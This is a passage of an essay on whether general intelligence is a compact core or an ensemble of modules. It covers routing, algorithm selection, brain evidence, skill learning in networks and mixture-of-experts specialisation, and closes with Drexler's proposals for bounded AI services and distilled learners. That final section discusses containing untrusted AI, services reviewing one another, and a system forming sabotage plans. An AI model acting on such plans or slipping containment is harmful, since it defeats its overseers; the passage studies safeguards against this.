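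Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, adds a limit to the shared pool. Many specialised processes run at once without awareness and compete for a small workspace. The winning process's output becomes available to all the others, which can then respond to it. Baars meant the theory mainly as an account of consciousness, but it also suggests how a mind could choose between competing modules without a central reasoner.

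But the competition works only if the modules' bids are comparable. If a chess module is wrong half the time but always bids with complete confidence, it will keep defeating a more accurate module that bids with less. Engineers who combine models from different companies would have to adjust the bids themselves or add a part that learns how much to discount each one. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) takes the second approach, using a shared workspace and a separate controller that chooses the modules. Its experiment tested how stable a language model's internal features were, so it doesn't show how well the controller would choose.

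### Combining modules through inner speech

The integrator has to combine what the modules produce as well as choose among them. Carruthers, in *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, argued that a mostly modular mind could do this by using its modules repeatedly. He started with a very simple module for deciding what to do, which takes the animal's strongest desire, say for water, and searches for a belief about how to satisfy it. It might find "if I reach the river, I can drink", and then "if I follow this path, I will reach the river". The path is right there, so the animal follows it. If the chain of beliefs gets too long, the module stops and moves on to the next strongest desire.

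This module accepts beliefs about any subject but can do little more than link them together, so it is a good example of a part that is broad without being intelligent.

Carruthers then added mental rehearsal, in which an animal imagines an action before taking it, and its modules respond to the imagined scene much as they would to a real one. In his example, a low-ranking chimpanzee knows where food is hidden and expects a dominant chimpanzee to take it from her, so she walks the other way and starts digging. When the dominant one pushes her aside to dig there, she doubles back and eats the food. Carruthers thought she must have imagined what would happen. He suggested that emotional reactions to imagined results make a plan more or less attractive, and cited patients with frontal brain damage who could reason sensibly about what they ought to do but failed to do it.

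Carruthers proposed that language lets people combine the results of different modules in one sentence. One module might supply a location and another a colour, giving "the food is to the left of the blue wall". When the person says this silently, the modules receive the sentence as input, and their responses may lead to a new sentence. A fairly simple process would suggest further sentences based on loose similarities and past associations. People would judge these suggestions as they already judge what others tell them, such as by checking whether a story is consistent and fits the facts. Carruthers admitted that this would require a few parts that are not modules.

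Carruthers's account depends heavily on the process that suggests sentences, because most loose associations lead nowhere and a mind that kept rehearsing bad ideas would get little done. He described where suggestions might come from but not how a simple process would produce enough good ones. Language models provide some support for the rest of his account, because they solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps and use that text as input. But the general model itself writes those steps, so this is not evidence that a simple process could produce good suggestions.

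### Learning which module to use

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described the task of choosing a method as a mathematical problem of its own. His "algorithm selection problem" has four ingredients: a set of problems, some features of those problems that a program can measure, a set of algorithms, and a measure of performance. If f(x) stands for the features of problem x, the task is to find a selection rule S that makes

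performance of S(f(x)) on x

as high as possible over the problems that matter. Sorting a list is a simple case. One method is very quick if the list is almost in order already, and another is better for long, jumbled lists. A selection rule could count the items, check how many neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, and choose accordingly.

Such rules can work very well. A program called SATzilla won medals in a 2007 competition for solving logical formulas, using mainly solvers that other people had written. It measured features of each formula, used simple statistical models to predict how long each solver would take, and ran the one with the shortest predicted time. This selection method encoded far less knowledge of logic than the solvers did.

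SATzilla had two big advantages. Its problems were all of one kind, so people had been able to work out which features to measure, and it could learn from many earlier runs. A system that meets a new kind of problem has neither advantage. A selection rule and its modules together make up one larger algorithm, so the "no free lunch" theorems also apply here, and no selection rule can be best over all possible problems.

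Could a system learn which module to use without understanding the problems at all? A method called Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s, comes surprisingly close. Suppose there are N modules and T rounds. In each round, every module has a loss between 0 for a perfect result and 1 for a complete failure. Hedge gives all the modules a weight of 1 at first, and after each round it multiplies each module's weight by

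e^(−η × loss)

where η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. It picks a module at random in each round, with probabilities in proportion to the weights. With 1,000 modules and 10,000 rounds, the best value of η is about 0.074, so each complete failure costs a module about 7% of its weight. If one module fails 10% of the time and another fails 30% of the time, the better one will typically have about four times the other's weight after 100 rounds, and nearly three million times its weight after 1,000.

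A short proof limits how badly Hedge can do. Let L be its total expected loss and L* the total loss of the best single module. The weights add up to N at the start, and at the end they add up to at least the weight of the best module, e^(−ηL*). One can also show that each round multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is Hedge's expected loss in that round. Over T rounds, therefore,

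e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the limit on the extra loss is then

L − L* ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

| Modules | Most extra loss in 10,000 rounds | Extra loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 186 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 263 | 2.6% |

With 100,000 times as many modules, the limit is only about two and a half times as high. Hedge needs no information about what the modules do or what the problems are about. The limit holds however the losses vary from round to round. This is the best mathematical evidence that an integrator can be very simple.

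But the comparison is with the best single module, and in a collection of specialists even that module may fail on most requests. Suppose each of ten modules handles a different subject perfectly and fails at everything else, and requests are spread evenly over the ten subjects. The best single module then fails on 9,000 of 10,000 requests. Matching it is a low standard, because a router that recognised the subject of each request would never fail.

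If somebody labels each request with its subject, the system can run a separate copy of Hedge for each subject. The total extra loss, compared with always using the right module, is at most 339. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 modules, the limit rises to 5,877, more than half the number of rounds, because each copy gets only about ten rounds to learn from. Somebody also has to supply the labels, which raises Fodor's question again about how to recognise a deal.

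Hedge doesn't generate combinations of modules either, but engineers can list combinations as if they were modules. For the 230,300 sets of four tools in the earlier carpentry example, the limit on the extra loss is only about 248. However, after every round, Hedge needs feedback on how well each set would have done, including the sets it didn't use.

A system that sees only the result of the module it picked learns much more slowly. For Exp3, a standard method for this case, the corresponding limit with 10 modules is 679 instead of 107. With 1,000 modules the limit is more than 11,000, so it guarantees nothing over 10,000 rounds. Some tasks, such as advising a company on a new factory, provide no clear result or provide one only years later.

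### Trying every program

If no one can say which method will work, a system could in principle try them all. Leonid Levin described an efficient way to do this in 1973. His universal search runs every possible program side by side and gives a program of n bits a share of about 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time, so that short programs get the most. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it, and it stops when it finds one that is correct. If some n-bit program would solve the problem in t steps, the search needs roughly

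2ⁿ × t

steps. It can solve any problem that has a solution program and an easy way to check answers, and it needs no knowledge of any subject. Theorists even call it optimal, because for a given solution program the factor 2ⁿ stays the same however large the problems become.

That factor makes the search useless for almost every problem. For a 100-bit program, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, the factor is roughly 10³⁰. If that program runs in one second, universal search would take about three trillion times the age of the universe to find the answer.

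A system can shorten the search by giving promising programs more time. If the right program gets a thousandth of the time, the search takes only about a thousand times as long as the program itself. The reduction from 10³⁰ to 1,000 comes entirely from knowing which programs are likely to work. For one kind of problem this knowledge can be narrow, as it was in SATzilla, but an integrator that has to make good guesses in every domain needs some knowledge of every domain.

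### Routers and orchestrators in use

The most widely used router so far was probably the one OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI said it trained the router partly on when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. OpenAI therefore had plenty of the feedback that a router needs to learn which model to choose.

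The router still had a bad start. Fortune (2025) reported that, after complaints, OpenAI brought back an earlier model, GPT-4o, for paying users and said it had fixed faulty routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routers, told the magazine he believed the router sometimes sent parts of the same request to different models, though he couldn't confirm it. OpenAI also let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, expected most people to want Auto.

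In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second use for routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models partway through a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic (quoted in Willison, 2025). The router made this decision separately for each message. A mistake by this router could affect someone in distress, so the integrator can also be a source of risk.

Then, in December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model. They now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they chose the reasoning model themselves. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) says that the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had reduced the number of daily users, because people preferred quick answers to better ones. OpenAI's release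 note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, instead justified the change as a way to "maximise choice". Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router.

In Rice's terms, the problem was the measure of performance, so this is not good evidence that routers can't tell hard questions from easy ones. A router that sends difficult questions to the better model does well if the measure is quality, and badly if speed or the number of daily users matters more. The company can't work out which of these it should want by improving the router.

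The episode is also limited evidence about systems of narrow experts. Both of the models behind the router could attempt almost any question, so a wrong choice usually meant a slower or weaker answer. Routing has to be more accurate when the modules can do less outside their own subjects, because an expert that knows only contract law may give a worthless answer to a question about kidneys.

The orchestrator that Belova and colleagues propose for their society of experts would have a harder task. In one of their examples, a user asks for an assessment of a new drug, and the orchestrator sends some of the work to a biochemistry expert and some to a legal one. To do that, it has to recognise that a question about a drug has a legal side, even if the user never mentions the law. This takes some legal knowledge, though much less than the legal expert has. Similarly, a family doctor knows less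 about hearts than a cardiologist and less about skin than a dermatologist, but knows enough about both to decide where to send a patient, and usually has the broadest practice of the three.

The integrator is not always the most capable model in the system. In the research tool Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Opus 4, then the company's strongest model, planned the work and assigned parts of it to copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. Nielsen and colleagues reversed this arrangement by training a small model to coordinate more skilled ones. Their coordinator was still a language model that could read a question on almost any subject, so it was not a specialist in the way a chess program is.

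In systems that do open-ended work, the integrator is usually at least as broad as any of the modules, though often not the most skilled. The clear exceptions have other help. SATzilla handled only one kind of problem, the very small routers inside some large networks learn together with the parts they choose between, and ChatGPT's router could rely on models that were already general.

A better test of AGI by addition would combine truly narrow experts with an integrator that could do little by itself, then test the system on kinds of problems its builders had not prepared for. If the system did well, its generality probably would not have come from the integrator. If it did well only after the builders replaced the integrator with a broad language model, they would also need to test that model alone to find out how much the experts added.

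## Whether ability carries over between domains: evidence from brains and trained models

DragonGod's two hypotheses disagree most sharply about transfer between domains. The compact hypothesis predicts a lot of it, and the ensemble hypothesis predicts very little. Brains and trained networks both provide evidence, but much of it is about shared machinery, which isn't quite the same, because two skills can use the same part of a brain without practice at one improving the other.

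### Brains

Face recognition provides some of the best evidence for domain-specific parts of the brain. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a weak current through the face-selective region of an epilepsy patient who had electrodes in his brain. The doctor's face seemed to him to turn into somebody else's, while other objects looked much the same. Yudkowsky had suspected that this region serves fine visual distinctions in general. In 2004, Bradley Duchaine and colleagues tested a similar idea on a man who had always been very bad at recognising faces. They taught him to tell apart "greebles", invented objects that look about as alike as faces do, and he learned as well as other people. His problem therefore seems to have been specific to faces, although one case can't settle the matter.

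General learning can produce specialised parts. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* cites research in which white babies aged three months recognised familiar faces from four racial groups, but by nine months recognised only those from their own. This result, like the one about monkey faces, is what we would expect from a general learning process that adapts to whatever faces a baby sees. Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face-selective regions. Experience isn't the whole explanation, since people blind from birth show face-selective responses in roughly the usual place when they feel models of faces with their hands.

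Experiments on ferrets are the most striking evidence for a general learner. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes how researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That part developed cells that respond to edges, like those in visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. This region can become essential to its new job. One woman, blind from early life, could no longer read braille after a stroke damaged the region, though her sense of touch was normal.

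The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that such cases show less change than they seem to. They think the regions already had the capacity for the new work, and that losing the usual input only made that capacity easier to see. Even if they are wrong, successfully exchanging one sense for another is only modest evidence that a single process could also learn law and chess, because sight, hearing and touch all require a brain to find patterns in a stream of signals.

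The strongest candidate for a general core in the brain is the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes. The psychologist John Duncan gave it this name because it becomes more active during hard tasks of almost every kind, whether with words, numbers or shapes. Duncan, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that people with more damage to this network did worse on tests of on-the-spot reasoning, while the amount of damage elsewhere didn't predict their scores. This finding supports Yudkowsky's side, but the network works alongside many specialised regions and may do something as limited as keeping track of goals and steps. If so, it would be a functional subsystem, which fits the view that generality comes from how the parts work together.

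Language is not the core that other abilities depend on. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found that the brain's language areas respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or puzzles. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who, after strokes, could not work out who did what to whom in a simple sentence but could still do arithmetic, including problems in which the order of the numbers mattered. This counts against the strongest form of Carruthers's idea that people combine the results of different modules by putting them into sentences, although the men had used language for decades before their strokes.

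None of this shows that practice transfers. In 2010, Adrian Owen and colleagues published a trial in which 11,430 people played online brain-training games for six weeks. The players got better at the games they practised, but not at other tests, even closely related ones. The ensemble hypothesis predicts this result. The result is also compatible with a shared network, if people use the network for everything but can't improve it much by practice. Engineers may be better able to improve a shared network in a machine, so the brain evidence is a better guide to how a mind can be organised than to how much an artificial one could gain from training.

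### Skills as separate units

Language models improve smoothly as they grow, yet some of their abilities seem to appear all at once. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offered an explanation that resembles Minsky's society of simple agents. They suggested that a network learns separate units of skill or knowledge, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a rule for continuing a numbered list, and at any moment the network has either learned it or not. The most useful quanta come first, and the kth most useful one helps with a share of predictions proportional to

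1 / k^(1 + α)

where α is a small positive number. After a network has learned the first n quanta, its remaining avoidable error comes from all the rarer ones. That error is roughly proportional to

1 / n^α

The sudden gains are so small and so numerous that together they look like a smooth curve.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, a network had to determine whether a string of 100 binary digits had an odd number of 1s in three particular positions. Some tasks were much more common than others. The networks learned each task rather suddenly, and learned the tasks roughly in order from most to least common, while their average error fell smoothly.

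For real language models, the measured α is about 0.083. If the theory is right, halving the avoidable error at that value takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. This is the same long tail as in Hanson's argument, but here a single training process learns all the pieces.

The direct evidence that language models learn quanta is thin. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 correct predictions by a very small language model and grouped them by how each would adjust the model's weights. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that group size would fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.08, and they measured 1.24. They thought the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the prediction passed, but the test was very lenient because any exponent from 1.04 to 1.44 would have passed too. Halving the error takes about 5 times as many quanta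 at one end of that range and more than 30 million times as many at the other. Performance on most individual predictions also improved at several model sizes rather than one. This could be because most predictions use several quanta, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that learning might simply be gradual.

In the 2023 theory, learning one quantum does not make another easier to learn. The only transfer comes from quanta that are useful in many domains, as a rule of grammar is. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly error falls during training, and proposes an alternative in which finishing one skill can start the learning of the next, like falling dominoes.

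Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, also let skills depend on one another. In their account, the time a network needs to learn a skill is proportional to

difficulty of the skill, given what the network already knows / share of examples that need it

A network that has to calculate x⁸ might do better to learn squaring first and then apply it three times. If a skill is ten times easier once the network has learned its prerequisite, it should take a tenth as long to learn.

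One experiment trained networks on logic tasks in which the answer to a "child" task depended on the answer to a "parent" task. When the child was only slightly more common than the parent in the training data, networks learned the parent first. When the child was five times as common, most networks learned it first, by a more direct route. So a network that could build one skill on another may not do so, and the mix of training data can determine whether it does.

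Language models learn skills in a fairly consistent order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed nine models through training on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. For example, one simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and a combination was to turn "run" into "RUNNING". The models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 between models. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic much later, and mostly learned combinations after their components.

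If a model masters two steps before it masters their combination, that is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. Suppose the model gets each step right 85% of the time. If its errors on the two steps are independent, it gets both right about 72% of the time, so each step has passed an 80% threshold while the combination has not. This would happen even if learning the steps hadn't helped the model learn anything else. A better test would be to withhold the simple tasks from training and see whether a network can still learn the combination.

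### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, ran this experiment on an artificial problem. A network received a string of 64 binary digits. In each of four simple tasks, it had to determine whether a particular set of four digits contained an odd number of 1s. The combined task was to do the same for all 16 of those digits together. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the combined one. None of the 40 trained on the combined task alone learned it, although they received just as many examples of it in each round of training.

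This result is less surprising given that there are 635,376 ways to choose 4 digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that learns the simple tasks can find the four small sets one at a time and then combine the four answers, but one trained only on the combined task gets almost no useful feedback until it has found most of the 16 digits.

This finding is awkward for anyone who hopes to build AGI from narrow modules. An engineer who wants an expert in one difficult subject may have to train it on many others first, and by then may already have something close to a general model. However, the researchers called the task contrived, and many narrow programs work without broad training. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from Go alone, and the researchers' counterexample is the self-driving car, which can drive without first learning from a large body of text. The experiment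 also concerns prerequisites, so it isn't evidence that practice at chemistry helps with music.

If broad training is necessary, engineers might still train a general network and cut a specialist out of it. The same researchers also tested this by training small networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then removing the units that mattered least to one family. Many of these networks kept enough ability at the other family that a little retraining restored some of what they had lost. The two families separated much more cleanly in one example, where the researchers first trained the network to do its work with fewer connections.

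They also turned a small general language model into a specialist in Python code by removing parts and retraining the rest. This took less data than training a specialist of the same size from scratch. But after moderate retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, so there was no obvious Python module to keep.

The model may still have had separate skills. A network can spread many skills across the same units in different patterns, much as two radio stations can broadcast through the same air and a tuner can pick out either one. Engineers couldn't simply remove or replace skills stored this way.

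### What "experts" inside language models specialise in

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has a collection of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them, such as 8 out of 128. Despite the name, in most of these models nobody assigns the experts subjects such as chemistry or law, and researchers have disagreed about what the experts learn to do.

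In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that three models relied heavily on the same few experts when answering exam questions in nine areas, from physics to law. In the layers they highlighted, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the router's total weight. When they blocked the committee in a single layer of one model, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. The committee looks a lot like a general core, and their examples suggest that it handles grammar and the framing of questions, while less-used experts handle technical terms.

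There are two reasons for caution. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether blocking other, equally busy experts would do as much damage, so the damage may show only that removing a large part of a layer hurts performance. They also recorded the router's choices mainly at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end in similar ways whatever their subject.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, instead found experts that perform very fine-grained tasks. One might close brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. That task occurs in only one kind of document, but it is a small operation, much narrower than knowledge of mathematics.

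Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, doubted that people can make much sense of how experts specialise. A router applies a simple formula to the model's internal representation of each token, so tokens with similar representations go to similar experts. The specialisation therefore comes from how the rest of the model represents its input. In the first layer of one model, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts whether the text was about daily life or programming. The experts differed more in later layers, where context has more influence.

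Looking inside the experts best reconciles these findings. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified the 6.25% of units that contributed most on each kind of text in six models. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these units, while samples from different domains shared only 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. So these models do have domain-specific units, but the units are spread across experts that also serve other domains, so studies of whole experts can miss them.

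Even these units don't correspond neatly to subjects, because they also depend on the format of the task. When Zhou and colleagues kept the subject or language the same but switched between multiple-choice questions and tasks that required a written answer, only about 35% of the most important units stayed the same.

Training can make a model's organisation more modular. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a model trained to route all the tokens in a document to experts from the same limited pool. Groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics and programming, although nobody had labelled the documents by subject. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered performance by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 points in an ordinary model. Keeping only an eighth lowered it by about 3 points, compared with about 15 in the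 ordinary model.

The complete model performed about as well as an ordinary one, though it was a point or two worse on several tests. This suggests that ordinary models are tangled largely because of how people train them, which is encouraging for anyone who wants modular systems. But the experts in EMO still share the layers that relate tokens to one another, and they learned together from a trillion tokens of mixed text. They are specialised parts of a general model, and engineers probably could not have got the same result by training them one by one.

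### Specialists against generalists

Comparing whole systems avoids the difficulty of finding modules inside a network. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares o1-ioi, a system specialised for programming contests, with o3, a later and more general model. OpenAI built o1-ioi from o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers. It gave o1 extra training on programming and added a procedure that people had designed for contests. The procedure generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped the ones that behaved alike on test inputs, and ranked the groups to decide what to submit. o3 used no part of this procedure.

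The table gives their ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests.

| System | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1807 | 134 |
| The same, with a simple filter for failed programs | 2092 | 285 |
| The full o1-ioi system | 2214 | 122 |
| o3 | 2724 | 510 |

About three quarters of the specialist o1-ioi's advantage over o1 came from filtering and selecting programs, and the rest came from the extra training. On problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi scored 213 points and o3 scored 396, with about 360 needed for a gold medal. o3 had also learned its own strategy of sometimes writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

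The general model clearly won, but this wasn't a fair test of generality against specialisation, because OpenAI had trained o3 for much longer by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. A specialist with equally long training might have done better still. Hand-designed procedures also remain useful. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar system of grouping and ranking to bring a general model with downloadable weights to a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad.

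Google DeepMind made much the same change of approach in mathematics. In 2024, it tested two specialised systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit, working from the English text, and reached the gold-medal standard.

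DeepMind had also given Gemini extra training on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and some advice on how to approach olympiad questions. The 2025 result shows that a single model could handle both geometry and algebra, but not how much of Gemini's success came from what it had learned about other subjects.

General models also produced the best-known mathematical results of 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it by working with Claude, which *AI May Have Helped Solve the Most Famous Problem in Maths* (Yates, 2026) describes as a large language model. *An Anthropic Mathematician Just Solved Math’s Most Famous Problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean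 and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI's models had produced in September.

People use Claude and Astra for almost everything, whereas AlphaProof was built for mathematics. Claude's success is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the hardest work in a field will require a system built only for that field. It is less clear evidence of transfer, because a large part of a general-purpose model's training may still have been on mathematics. The Riemann proof also depended on Lean, a highly specialised tool, and on a mathematician who knew what to ask for.

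*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who thought the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He may well be right, but his prediction, like Sutton's lesson, is about a general method, which might still need a new set of tasks for each domain.

Protein structure prediction is probably the best example of a task where specialized models still lead. AlphaFold compares a protein with related ones from other species and predicts the positions of its atoms. A general language model can discuss the result, but it normally has to call AlphaFold or a similar program to get an accurate structure. The data are unusual, the answer is a three-dimensional shape, and few of the skills a model gains from reading seem to help.

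Yet AlphaFold has become more general. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It beat programs specialised for some of those combinations. The same physics governs all these molecules, so it makes sense that one model could learn about them together. Specialised models may be least likely to be overtaken by more general ones where a whole family of problems has little in common with everything else.

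### Adding skills inside one model

These contests all have the same weakness as evidence. A general model that beats a specialist may have a general ability, or it may have learned skills specific to that domain. Companies often train general models by reinforcement learning on one domain after another, starting with mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. They may then add science questions, office work or web browsing. This is a kind of AGI by addition, except that the additions go into one set of weights and nobody can take them out again.

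Research on older models suggests that ability carries over to some domains more than others. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared six domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they were trained on other domains. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they mostly needed training on those tasks. Mathematics, programming and science had probably been much more common in the text the models originally learned from, so training on other domains may have helped them use knowledge they already had, without adding much that was new.

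If that is the usual pattern, the original training on text gives a model most of its breadth, and reinforcement learning makes some of those abilities reliable. Developers would still have to supply tasks for any domain that people rarely write about. An AI could write the tasks, which would make adding a domain much cheaper, but a person or program would still need a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

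A better experiment would hold back an entire domain. Suppose researchers invent a new kind of engineering problem, with rules that appear nowhere in a model's training data, and the model solves 20% of the problems. They train one copy on the new domain and a second copy, with the same amount of computing, on ten other domains. They could then calculate

transfer = gain from training on the other domains / gain from training on the new domain

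If the first copy reaches 60% and the second reaches 50%, transfer is 30/40, or 0.75, which supports the compact hypothesis. If the second copy reaches only 24%, transfer is 0.1, and most of the model's ability must come from separate skills. Both copies should have the same tools, and none of those tools should solve the new problems for them.

The researchers should also measure how quickly each copy can learn the new domain. The most defensible form of the ensemble hypothesis is that a mind gets better at making specialists. If so, the second copy might still score only 24% at first but need far fewer examples than the original model to reach 60%. A fixed collection of modules would show neither a higher initial score nor faster learning. To test the view that generality comes from how the parts are joined, the researchers would freeze the specialised parts, train only whatever coordinates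 them, and see whether that alone produced most of the gain on the new problems.

The 2025 work by Michaud and colleagues suggests a second test. If a general model is a large set of task-specific circuits, engineers should in principle be able to move the circuits for one subject into a much smaller model that is just as good at that subject. If a single algorithm produces most of the general model's ability, the small model will either be worse at the subject or also be good at many others. Their Python specialist doesn't settle the question because they didn't measure what else it could still do.

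## The case that modular systems would be easier to align

People who expect modular AI to be easier to align mostly think so because it would give engineers more control. If engineers could keep a system's skills in separate modules, they could decide what each module is for, what information it has and whether it stays switched on. When skills are mixed together in one network, it is hard to test or remove one without disturbing the others.

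### Services with bounded tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest version of the case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people picture advanced AI as a mind because human minds are the only high-level intelligence they know. He thought they should instead ask which services they want and how to supply them, and he called the result "comprehensive AI services".

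Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need extensive knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task begins when a text arrives and ends when the translation is finished. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, any computing it uses for something else is waste, and training will tend to remove it. Drexler concluded that a system can have enormous knowledge of the world without making plans for it.

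He also wanted to keep the development of AI systems separate from their use. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to be able to build better translation systems. A separate development service can collect data from many copies, then train, test and release a new version, just as makers of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. Each copy in use stays fixed, so people rely on the same version that was tested.

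When people need something new done, the development service makes a service to do it. The pool of services is therefore generally capable, but no single agent in it has to be, and none needs goals as broad as the pool's abilities. This design is much closer to DragonGod's ensemble, which makes its own specialists, than to a fixed collection of modules.

Drexler argued that a group of highly rational AIs need not behave like one big agent, although many people who worried about AI had assumed it would. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some score, which seemed to support the assumption. Drexler replied that a bounded service can satisfy the theorem trivially, because a program that acts only once can't contradict itself and so counts as rational whatever it does.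 A group of rational agents also need not maximise anything. When two chess programs play each other, both try to win, but there is no score that both are trying to raise.

Separate services could also check one another. Engineers already compare rival designs, send them for independent review and pay people to attack them. Drexler thought these methods would still work with superintelligent services if the reviewers were different enough from the designers. One agent reviewing its own work gives much less protection.

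The main objection is that nothing keeps the services bounded. Drexler accepted much of this. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thought somebody would probably build a general agent unless others prevented it, since services able to design almost anything could design one. He hoped that by then other services would be good enough at security to contain it.

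His point about waste is also weaker than it looks. Training removes a useless computation only if it takes up enough capacity to matter, and a large network may have plenty to spare. A flaw in the development service could also enter every service it makes afterwards. AI companies now train models centrally and release fixed versions, as in his design, but their leading products are general models that people use for almost everything.

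### Separating learning from knowledge

Drexler had earlier proposed a stricter way to limit what each part knows. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, imagined an emergency in which AI systems can improve AI very quickly, nobody understands how they work, companies are going to use them anyway, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling them. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description of something. His plan has four steps:

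1. A capable AI rewrites a learning system to be as small as possible, on condition that the result can still learn whatever people teach it.
2. People make copies of the small learner and teach each copy one specialised subject, using material they have checked.
3. Each specialist begins every task from the same saved state, so it can't build up information from one task to the next.
4. Engineers combine the specialists into a system that can do broader work.

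The first step relies on knowledge taking up space. A baby can learn any language but is born without the vocabulary of any of them. A learner under pressure to be small would also drop vocabulary, because it takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later. Drexler argued that the learner would lose any dangerous plans as well. A plan to sabotage a particular power station has to include facts about power stations, and a system doesn't need those facts to learn.

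He sketched a system for engineering design. One specialist module talks to the customer and exchanges sketches. Another turns the conversation into a formal description of the physical problem. Others generate designs, test them in simulation and save the best ones in a catalogue. The modules that do the engineering never need to learn a human language, so they would have little chance to learn about the people they work for.

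Under the plan, a system that nobody yet trusts does the rewriting. Drexler's answer was to restart from a version saved before the system became dangerous. That is sensible if people can tell which version was still safe. He admitted that it may also be extremely hard to judge how much a specialist could infer from informal knowledge about the world. Restarting the specialist after every task limits what it can piece together over time, but not what it can work out within one task.

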